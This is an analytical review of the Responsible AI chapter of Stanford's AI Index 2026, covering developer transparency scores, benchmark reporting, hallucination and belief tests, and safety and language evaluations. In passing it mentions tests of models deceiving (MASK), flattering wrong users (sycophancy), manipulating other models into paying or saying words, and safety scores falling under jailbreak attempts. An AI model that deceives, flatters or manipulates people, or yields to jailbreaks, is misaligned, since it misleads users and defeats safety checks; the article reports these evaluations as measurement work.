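# The responsible AI chapter of Stanford's AI Index 2026

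## What the chapter is and what it means by responsible AI

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that gathers data on artificial intelligence, including research output, test results, investment, laws and public opinion. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April 2026 and has nine chapters and more than 400 pages. Its third chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), covers how safe, truthful, fair and open AI systems are, and what companies and governments do about it.

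A steering committee from universities and industry oversees the Index. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California chairs it, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International is co-chair, and Sha Sajadieh of Stanford edits the report. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an outside wiki page, lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys as supporters. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs all make models that Chapter 3 grades, and the committee includes James Manyika of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Yoav Shoham of Stanford and AI21 Labs. These ties are close enough that a reader should know of them, although Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent and the chapter does not obviously favor its backers. Its tables show that Google and OpenAI did not report results on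 most safety benchmarks.

The authorship of Chapter 3 is less clear in 2026 than in the previous two years. The 2024 and 2025 chapters, both titled *Responsible AI*, credit Anka Reuel alone for text and analysis (Reuel, 2024; Reuel, 2025). The 2026 chapter has no such credit. Stanford HAI instead thanks eighteen people, not including Reuel, for contributing data, analysis, advice or comment. At least five of them are from the consultancy McKinsey & Company, which ran the chapter's company survey with the Index. The report also discloses that its authors used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit drafts.

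### Where the numbers come from

Most of the chapter's numbers come from outside databases and leaderboards, and many are benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model, so that results can be compared. The chapter uses benchmarks mainly to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers publish their own results, along with known risks, in a model card or system card. Some tests add jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

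The table sorts the material in the 2026 chapter by origin.

| Origin | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outside database | AI Incident Database | Events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, after review by human editors |
| Outside database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents in news reports, through an automatic search in many languages |
| Outside database | Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much a developer discloses about its main model, from 0 to 100 |
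| Outside database | Global Index on Responsible AI | Laws, government programmes and civil-society work in 138 countries |
| Outside database | Maps from UNESCO, UNCTAD and All Tech Is Human | National readiness assessments, data protection laws, AI safety institutes |
| Outside test | Vectara's HHEM leaderboard | False information in summaries of news articles |
| Outside test | Artificial Analysis: AA-Omniscience and Openness Index | Factual reliability on 6,000 questions; openness of a model's weights, data and methods |
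| Outside test | KaBLE | Whether a model can tell knowledge from belief |
| Outside test | INTIMA, and a study of Replika users | How chatbots behave as companions |
| Outside test | HELM Safety | Average score over five tests of safety and bias |
| Outside test | AILuminate, from MLCommons | Responses to hazardous prompts, with and without jailbreaks |
| Outside test | HELM Arabic, Indic LLM Arena, Slovene DIALECT-COPA | Performance in Arabic, in Indian languages and in a Slovenian dialect |
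| Outside research | Three papers on trade-offs | What improving one dimension does to the others |
| Survey | AI Index and McKinsey | Company policies, risks, incidents and budgets |
| Own count | Benchmark reporting tables | Which benchmarks developers report for their leading models |
| Own count | Conference papers | Responsible AI papers at six AI conferences |

Some of the chapter's outside measures are partly the work of Stanford colleagues and the AI Index's own contributors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the HELM tests come from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The chapter's eighteen contributors include Rishi Bommasani, who was first author on the transparency index's 2024 round, and Nestor Maslej, who co-authored that round and edited the 2025 AI Index.

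The survey is harder to assess. Reuel's 2025 appendix describes its first wave as covering more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. For the second wave, neither the 2026 chapter nor its appendix gives a sample size, though Stanford HAI does state that nobody from China took part. (The report's economy chapter relies on a different McKinsey survey, with 1,993 respondents.)

Some of the apparent growth in conference papers on responsible AI could come from a change in how the team counts them. The team searches conference websites for keywords such as "group fairness" or "red teaming" and then checks whether the hits belong. For the 2025 edition, people did all of the checking. For the 2026 edition, according to Stanford HAI, people checked only papers with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model labelled the rest from titles and abstracts. Both editions give the same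 total for 2024, 1,278 papers, which suggests that the new method was used only for the newest year.

### Three layers and fourteen dimensions

The chapter defines responsible AI as the practices and governance mechanisms that should make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and make them perform as intended. It then divides the subject into fourteen dimensions, in three layers:

- **What systems should achieve:** validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness and bias, transparency and auditability, explainability, autonomy and human agency, environmental sustainability, and factuality and truthfulness.
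- **How developers and users control risks:** security, safety and robustness.
- **Who is accountable:** accountability and liability, and human oversight and contestability, meaning that people can challenge or override a decision made with AI.

The chapter gives each dimension a definition, an example and a list of reference documents. Most of these documents are official frameworks, including the EU's ethics guidelines, the OECD's AI principles and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The choice of dimensions therefore follows what public bodies already ask of AI systems rather than what can be measured.

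The example for fairness is a bank with a credit-scoring model. Before using the model, the bank compares approval rates and error rates across demographic groups, documents what it finds and takes steps against bias. These two comparisons can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 800 in the first but only 600 in the second would repay a loan. A model that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors in either group, yet it approves 80% of the first and 60% of the second. If the bank instead approves 70% of each, it has to turn away 100 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 100 in the second who will not. Which comparison should take priority depends on the model's purpose and the law. Stanford HAI makes the same point about measurement in general, saying that a fairness metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinical one.

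The other two layers would apply to the same bank. For security and robustness, it would have to protect the model from tampering and check that it still works when economic conditions change. It would also need a named person who is responsible for the model's decisions, and a way for rejected applicants to have a human review the decision.

Reuel's 2024 and 2025 chapters had a much smaller scheme. They defined six terms: privacy, data governance, fairness, transparency, explainability, and security and safety. Privacy and data governance shared a heading, as did transparency and explainability, and the other two terms had a heading each. The chapters illustrated all six with one imaginary platform that recommends medical treatments. Reuel left sustainability and reliability to other parts of the report. Both are now dimensions of responsible AI, although the energy and emissions figures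 are still in Chapter 1.

### What the chapter can follow from year to year

The chapter's definition of responsible AI has grown faster than the data available to measure it. In the overview, Stanford HAI acknowledges that nobody collects standardized data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability from year to year. For privacy, the chapter relies on country scores and a map of data protection laws. These describe rules, but companies can misuse personal data even in a country with good rules. For fairness, the chapter uses country scores and tests of how well models handle languages other than English. HELM Safety includes a test of social bias, called BBQ, but the chapter charts only the average of all five tests. For explainability, the chapter has little beyond a count of papers and one of the trade-off studies.

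Only three of the fourteen dimensions have a score for models or developers that a reader can set beside one in the 2025 edition:

- transparency, through the Foundation Model Transparency Index
- safety, through HELM Safety
- factuality, through Vectara's leaderboard, though the 2026 chart covers a different set of models

Other yearly series span the dimensions. They track reported harm (the incident count, since 2012), research attention (the paper count, since 2019) and company practice (the McKinsey survey, since 2024). None of them measures whether AI systems have become fairer or more private.

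Part of the difficulty is that the chapter's contents change each year. The 2024 chapter had a special section on AI and elections, in a year when 4 billion people were expected to vote. The 2025 chapter ended with special topics on election misinformation and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The 2026 chapter drops elections and adds sections on AI companions, the gap between English and other languages, country scores, and trade-offs between dimensions. It also leaves out agents, apart from some questions in the McKinsey survey. This is odd because Stanford HAI notes in the same report's top takeaways that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12% to about 66%.

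The measures also change between editions. To assess overall model safety, Reuel used the benchmark DecodingTrust in 2024, and HELM Safety and AIR-Bench in 2025. The 2026 chapter uses HELM Safety and AILuminate. The company survey came from the consultancy Accenture in 2024, from Accenture and McKinsey in 2025, and from McKinsey alone in 2026. Four measures appear in all three editions: the incident count, the transparency index, the paper counts and the comparison of which benchmarks developers report.

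### Dates, highlights and headlines

Each edition is named for the year it appears (the edition year) and mostly reports on the year before (the data year). The 2026 edition's total of 362 incidents is for 2025, and the 2025 edition's total of 233 is for 2024. Some figures are more recent than the data year. The OECD monitor's series runs into January 2026, and some of the model tests include systems from February and March 2026. Others are older. Researchers collected the answers behind the Global Index on Responsible AI between November 2023 and February 2024, before the EU's AI Act became law, so its country scores are almost two years out of date as a picture of 2025.

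The chapter's findings also change when they are summarized. The chapter opens with eight highlights, which most press reports repeat. The full report opens with fifteen top takeaways, and the sixth condenses Chapter 3 into a few lines. In the body of the chapter, Stanford HAI reports that developers seldom publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, but adds that this need not mean neglect, because the companies do run internal tests. The highlight omits that qualification. The heading of the sixth takeaway changes the finding to "safety benchmarks lagging", which is a different claim, since good benchmarks can exist without companies reporting results on them. The launch announcement, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), goes further and describes the systems for governing and evaluating AI as "falling dangerously behind". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026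 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) refers to "mounting safety problems".

At least one number in the chapter's highlights is described incorrectly. According to the third highlight, AI-specific governance roles "grew 17% in 2025". In the body, 17% is the share of surveyed organizations that give such roles primary responsibility for AI governance, up from 14% the year before.

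## What AI developers disclose

In the 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI measures disclosure by counting which safety and fairness tests developers report for their leading models, and by using two outside scores of how open developers are about building and running those models. The evidence supports the chapter's broad conclusion that developers reveal little about risks and training, but some of the numbers exaggerate the problem, and one is based on a misreading.

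### The benchmark reporting tables

Each year the Index team chooses a set of leading models and a set of tests, and ticks a cell where a developer has published a result. A tick shows that a result exists, whatever the score. The 2026 table covers seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Mistral 3 Large, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. It lists nine tests:

| Test | What it measures |
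|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question gives too little information |
| HarmBench | How often a model complies with harmful requests, including under attack |
| Cybench | Whether a model can solve hacking exercises |
| SimpleQA | Whether a model answers short factual questions correctly |
| Toxic WildChat | How a model responds to toxic messages from real chatbot conversations |
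| StrongREJECT | How well a model resists jailbreaks |
| WMDP | How much a model knows that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks |
| MakeMePay | Whether a model can talk another model into giving it money |
| MakeMeSay | Whether a model can trick another model into saying a particular word |

A full column would show that a developer is open about its test results, but not that its model is safe. Cybench, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test abilities that people could misuse, so a high score is a sign of risk.

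Only 5 of the 63 cells have a tick. Claude Opus 4.5 has three, GPT-5.2 has one (for StrongREJECT) and Mistral 3 Large has one. The matching table for capability tests, such as mathematics and coding, has 36 ticks in 63 cells. The previous two editions had fuller tables for responsible AI:

| Edition | Models | Tests | Cells with a result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 9 of 25 | 36% |
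| 2025 | 7 | 9 | 17 of 63 | 27% |
| 2026 | 7 | 9 | 5 of 63 | 8% |

Only one of the five tests in the 2024 table, BBQ, also appears in the later tables, so the 2024 figure is a poor starting point for a trend. The other four were TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen and BOLD, which test for falsehoods, toxic language and bias. The 2025 and 2026 tables are easier to compare because they use the same nine tests.

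Most of the fall from 17 ticks to 5 comes from OpenAI. Stanford HAI's 2025 table included two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4.5, with six ticks each. The 2026 table has one OpenAI model, with one tick, and a Mistral model in place of the other. Six developers appear in both years. Counting one model from each, their total fell from 11 ticks out of 54 to 4. That is still a large drop, but OpenAI accounts for five of the seven lost ticks. Google and DeepSeek each lost their only tick, Anthropic kept its three, and Meta and xAI had none in either year.

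The chapter's first highlight begins by stating that responsible AI benchmarking "is increasing". If that means developers are reporting more results, these counts from the chapter's own table show the opposite. Stanford HAI may mean that more tests exist, since the overview mentions an expansion of safety benchmarks. That is plausible, but the chapter does not give the number of tests available each year. The second half of the highlight, that reporting is sparse, is much better supported.

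### Less disclosure, or an old list?

The fall could mean that developers now disclose less about safety, or that they report different tests and the Index's list is out of date.

The Index's updates to its tables support the second explanation. Between 2025 and 2026, the Index revised its capability list by dropping one mathematics test, moving to a newer edition of another and adding four tests, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. It did not change its responsible AI list. At least three of the nine tests on that list (SimpleQA, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay) come from OpenAI, so the list suited OpenAI's earlier reports particularly well, and the table was bound to have more gaps when OpenAI changed its choice of tests.

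The table can miss tests that developers have disclosed. Grok 4.1's column is empty for both responsible AI and capabilities, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes tests for abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve both useful and harmful ends. According to VentureBeat, the tests included MakeMeSay, so at least one of the table's 58 empty cells should have a tick. The Decoder also found results in the card for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and for MASK, a test of deception. Neither is on the Index's list. xAI published both results even though they were worse than those for Grok 4.

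Some developers also appear to disclose too little or too late. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) asked xAI whether a system card for Grok 4 existed and got no answer. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results. The system card for Grok 4.1 refers to one for Grok 4, so a card did appear later. Fortune also reported that Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing the models' system cards.

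A better check is whether developers publish any risk results, on tests of their own choosing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published capability results for their main model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results when they released it. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. An outdated list cannot explain the gap between capability and risk reporting. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a product, whereas risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

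The gap between capability and risk reporting is therefore real, but the fall from 17 ticks to 5 is weak evidence that the gap grew in 2025. Much of the fall comes from OpenAI's choice of tests and a list that had not been updated.

The internal tests that Stanford HAI mentions as a caveat do little to help outsiders compare models, because developers rarely publish results on tests that other companies also use. If one company's model card reports a deception test and another's reports a jailbreak test, readers can't tell from the results which model is safer, however detailed the cards are. Stanford HAI's 2024 chapter suggested three reasons why developers choose different tests. Models may already score so well on older tests that the results no longer distinguish them, new tests keep appearing without agreed reporting standards, and developers may pick tests on which their models do well.

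### How the transparency index works

The chapter's main measure of transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). It scores developers rather than their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 round, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how people use it and how the company enforces its rules. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much computing power the final training run used.

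Two members of the research team independently score each company on every indicator, then settle any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 scores. The companies then see their results and can correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A high score therefore reflects a company's willingness to work with the researchers as well as its general openness.

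The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. (The exact figure for 2025 is 40.69, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, rounds it to 41.) The 13 scores were:

95, 72, 66, 46, 41, 39, **35**, 32, 31, 26, 18, 14, 14

The 13 companies' mean score is about 41, but the median is 35, which is OpenAI's score. The mean is higher because of IBM's 95. Without IBM, the other twelve companies average about 36. Eight of the 13 score below the mean, so the median better describes a typical company.

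IBM's high score also distorts some of the chapter's comparisons between groups. Stanford HAI reports that developers of open models, meaning companies that let anyone download their main model, tend to score better. The five open developers average 50, against 35 for the eight closed ones, but their median is lower, at 32 against 37. The chapter also credits "EU AI Act signatories" with higher scores. The Act is a law, and what companies sign is a voluntary code of practice that helps them comply with it. Signatories average 11 points more than the rest, but only 4 points more if IBM is excluded.

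### What lies behind the fall from 58 to 40

The companies in the index changed between 2024 and 2025. Five that had averaged about 63 dropped out, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Following the same companies over time gives a smaller fall:

| Companies compared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
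| Nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | n/a | 55 | 49 |
| Six scored in all three years | 36 | 54 | 43 |

For the nine companies in both rounds, the average fell by 6 points instead of 17. Seven of the nine scored lower, including Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, and Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. The other two scored higher. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

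The questions also changed: the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. Several became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. A few became easier. For example, a company can now earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming that supplier. Even the 6-point fall therefore reflects changes in the questions as well as changes in what companies disclose.

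The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, often with facts it had never published before, and this accounted for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only seven companies prepared their own, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. The seven companies averaged 54 and the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. On six indicators that outsiders can check without a company's help, such as whether it publishes a log of model changes, the seven averaged 4.6 points and the other six averaged 3.5.

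The clearest evidence of a decline comes from individual disclosures. Wan and colleagues compared answers to the indicators that had not changed and found several cases where companies had stopped sharing information:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.
- Meta still named the type of chip it used for training, but no longer how many.
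- Mistral's main model went from open to closed.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025, and none of the three received a score.

The chapter's sixth highlight, that AI companies grew less transparent, is therefore right about most of the companies that researchers can follow, but the drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change. The chapter does not mention the new indicators, although Stanford HAI's own article about the transparency index does.

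Some companies defend their secrecy. Google told the researchers that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs but point out that Google and Anthropic both describe how they protect their models from theft, a subject where secrecy might seem most justified. They also argue that the wide spread of scores shows how much disclosure depends on each company's choice. IBM earned every point for disclosing what goes into its model, but its example may not apply to the largest developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that spends far more on a model has more to lose by revealing how it was made.

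### A misread scale in the Openness Index

The chapter's other transparency measure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Stanford HAI reports that most leading models score between 2 and 16. It mistakenly describes these scores as "out of 100", but the chart shows points out of 18.

Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, a model can earn up to 6 points for availability (whether people can download it and what the licence allows), up to 6 for sharing its training data, and up to 6 for disclosing its methods and code. Artificial Analysis converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. A model with 16 points scores 16 ÷ 18 × 100, or about 89, which matches the score that Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* lists for Olmo 3 32B Think, one of the two top models in the chapter's chart.

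The real range in the chart is therefore about 11 to 89, and the typical model, with 7 points, scores 39. The corrected finding is that a few models are very open, many can be downloaded but come with little information about their training, and closed models score lowest. Claude 4.5 Haiku is the only closed model in the chart, but on the full leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast each score 6. Low scores are therefore normal for closed models from the biggest developers, but not for all leading models.

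### What has changed since April 2026

Developers still publish system cards, but the tests in them keep changing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the same month as the AI Index, groups its tests by risk, including malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes WMDP, which is on the Index's list, but its section on cyber capabilities uses two tests that are not, CyberGym and HackerBench. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on August 12 and corrected its results on several tests, including MASK and HackerBench, five days later. The Index team compiles its table once a year from a fixed list of tests, which will make it hard to keep the table current.

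New laws may have more effect on what companies publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers to release a summary of their training data, and regulators have been able to penalize those that don't since August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the EU's template for these summaries and expect scores on training data to improve starting with the 2026 round.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and control severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from January 1, 2027, but will give them 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and goes further by requiring yearly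 independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

A published safety framework describes how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but it does not provide results from tests that every company has run. Developers could therefore become more open under these laws while the Index's benchmark table stays almost empty.

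## What the factuality, safety and fairness tests show

Because developers publish few results on shared tests, the chapter relies mostly on outside testers for evidence of how models behave. The factuality tests are the most informative, although the chapter misreads some of their results. The safety tests either give most models similar scores or leave out recent models. The language tests show that some models fail almost completely in a regional dialect. The claim that improving one property harms others rests on three narrow studies.

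### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience tests a model's factual recall without web search or other tools. Its 6,000 questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. Models are instructed to decline to answer unless they are confident.

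The test produces three scores, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The AA-Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining carries no penalty. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

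Correct answers don't appear in this formula. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than how often its answers are wrong. Take two imaginary models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Declined | 10 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |

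Model A answers three times as many questions correctly as Model B, and its answers are more reliable, but its hallucination rate is three times as high.

Something similar happened with real models tested by Jackson and colleagues, who found a hallucination rate of 26% and accuracy of 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 81% and 39% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. These figures imply that Haiku got about 22% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it declined to answer far more often. Declining is useful because a person who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but it does not make the answers Haiku gives more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

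In the 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates for 26 models, from 22% for Grok 4.20 Beta to 94% for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B. Fifteen have rates above 80%. Stanford HAI interprets a lower rate as a sign that a model either knows more or is better at recognizing when it is unsure, but only the second interpretation follows from the formula.

The range is also a poor guide to how often chatbots make mistakes in everyday use. Artificial Analysis built the test from facts that only an expert would be likely to know, and tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. Many everyday questions are easier, and a chatbot can often search for the answer.

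### AA-Omniscience results in autumn 2026

Newer models have much lower rates, but the most knowledgeable models do not always have the lowest ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The lowest rate on its leaderboard that month was 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

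In October Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version without the questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its scores are not directly comparable with the chapter's. The lowest rates in the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

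The published scores also make it possible to work out how often two of the leading models were right and wrong on the new version:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon makes less than a quarter as many errors. Carbon leads on the Index because the formula penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Fable could still be the better choice for someone who can easily check answers. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

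### Vectara's test of summaries

The chapter's other hallucination test measures how often a model adds false information when it summarizes a document. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, gives each model a set of articles to summarize and tells it to use only what they contain. A detection model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

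Hallucination rates are far lower on Vectara's test because the model is given the facts. DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience, while an experimental version has a rate of 5.3% on Vectara's test.

The 15 models in the 2026 chart have hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4%, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for the top models a year earlier. Stanford HAI notes that the newer chart covers different models but does not mention that the test also changed. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and harder, and revised its instructions to the models. It then retested many of the old models and found much higher rates, which it attributes to the new articles.

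The chapter still describes the documents as news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, but its figures appear to come from the new set, which also includes legal, medical and technical texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate is 3.3% in both the chapter and Vectara's announcement of the new test. Ant Group's Finix S1-32B scored 0.6% in October 2025, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, and 1.8% in the chapter. The harder test therefore probably explains most of the rise, and the two charts are not good evidence that models became worse at summarizing.

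The chart also makes leading models look better than they are, because it shows only the 15 lowest rates. Vectara measured rates of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 when it launched the new test, but none of these models is in the chart.

### KaBLE and false beliefs

KaBLE tests whether a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 500 true statements and altered each one to make a false counterpart. They put each of the 1,000 statements into 13 question templates, which gave 13,000 questions.

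One true statement is that QR codes were invented in Japan, and its false counterpart is that they were invented in the UK. In one template, the user says they believe the false version and then asks, "Do I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK?" The model can choose yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief.

GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. The chapter, which uses a later version of the study with 24 models, also reports that DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. R1 is an extreme case, since the newer models averaged 62.6% on false first-person beliefs and the older ones 52.5%, according to Stanford HAI.

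Models did better when the false belief belonged to someone else. GPT-4o scored about 87% when the believer was "James" or "Mary", about 23 points higher than when the believer was the user. The larger drop, from 98.2% to 64.4%, is between true beliefs and false ones.

A model may not deserve to lose marks for correcting the user. People rarely ask what they themselves believe, so a model could reasonably take the question as a request to check the facts. Some of the results fit this reading. GPT-4 scored 22% on false first-person beliefs, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, which suggests that it was consistently rejecting the claims. In questions about James and Mary, adding that the other person did not share the belief raised accuracy on false statements by almost 12 points. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that repeating the word "believe" made the task clearer.

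There is still a good case for marking "no" as wrong. The model can explain its reasoning before it chooses, so it can point out the user's mistake and still answer yes. Suzgun and colleagues argue that in medicine and counselling, a patient needs the listener to acknowledge a belief even if it is false. The scoring fairly tests whether a model reads the question literally, but a low score is weak evidence that the model can't tell beliefs from facts.

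The chapter warns that a model could base a diagnosis on a patient's mistaken belief, but models lost marks in the test for a different failure, refusing to accept that the user held a false belief. When a user stated a false belief and asked whether it was true, GPT-4o avoided endorsing it 93.4% of the time. Another result supports the warning better. GPT-4o rejected 83.6% of false statements when asked about them directly, but only 72.4% when the user claimed to know they were true.

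The chapter's second highlight mistakenly combines results from two benchmarks, KaBLE and AA-Omniscience. It begins with the difficulty of telling knowledge from belief, then gives AA-Omniscience's range of 22% to 94%, which it attributes to "a new accuracy benchmark", followed by the KaBLE scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Neither model is among the 26 in the AA-Omniscience chart. United Nations University repeated the mistake in its summary of the report, presenting all the figures as results of one test of knowledge and belief. It also described the fall in GPT-4o's score as the difference between a user's false belief and someone else's.

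### Safety scores that no longer separate models

HELM Safety averages five tests, which cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the benchmark may no longer be detailed enough to tell leading models apart.

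Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 1.00 on four of the tests and 0.60 on the fifth averages 0.92, the same as a model that scores 0.92 on all five. High averages show that most recent models handle these prompts well, but a difference of a few hundredths is a poor basis for choosing between them.

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 types of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades models on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The chapter names six systems that earned "Very Good". Three had external safety filters (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large), and three did not (Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Phi 4). All six models came out in 2024. The chapter's seventh highlight calls the models with good grades "frontier models", but they were no longer among the most capable by April 2026.

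A separate AILuminate test compares each model's normal safety score with its score under jailbreak attempts. Stanford HAI writes in the highlight that safety fell "across all models tested", but in the body that nearly every system's score dropped, some by a full grade or more. Either version is good evidence for the general finding that deliberate attacks weaken safety. But the test is a trial release that identifies models only by number, so readers can't tell which developers' defenses held up best or whether any of the models are recent.

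### Arabic, Indian languages and a Slovenian dialect

The chapter's fairness tests of models mainly concern language. Its fifth highlight is that AI works best in English and that the gap is wider than global benchmarks suggest. The dialect results are strong evidence that models work badly for some speakers, but the Arabic and Indian results provide little evidence about the gap with English.

HELM Arabic averages scores from seven Arabic-language tests. LLM-X, from the company Arabic.ai, came first with 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.82 and GPT-5.1 with 0.81. Stanford HAI treats this as a sign that regional models can beat global ones on local tests. Arabic.ai helped to develop HELM Arabic, so LLM-X's first place needs independent confirmation. Jais-adapted-7b, another model built for Arabic, scored 0.53, so regional origin doesn't guarantee a good score. More importantly, HELM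 Arabic does not compare the same models in Arabic and English, which is necessary to support the highlight's claim.

In the Indic LLM Arena, people rate models' answers in more than 20 Indian languages. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash took the top three places, and the chart includes no model built specifically for Indian languages. The chapter sees a "similar pattern" in these results, but they suggest the opposite.

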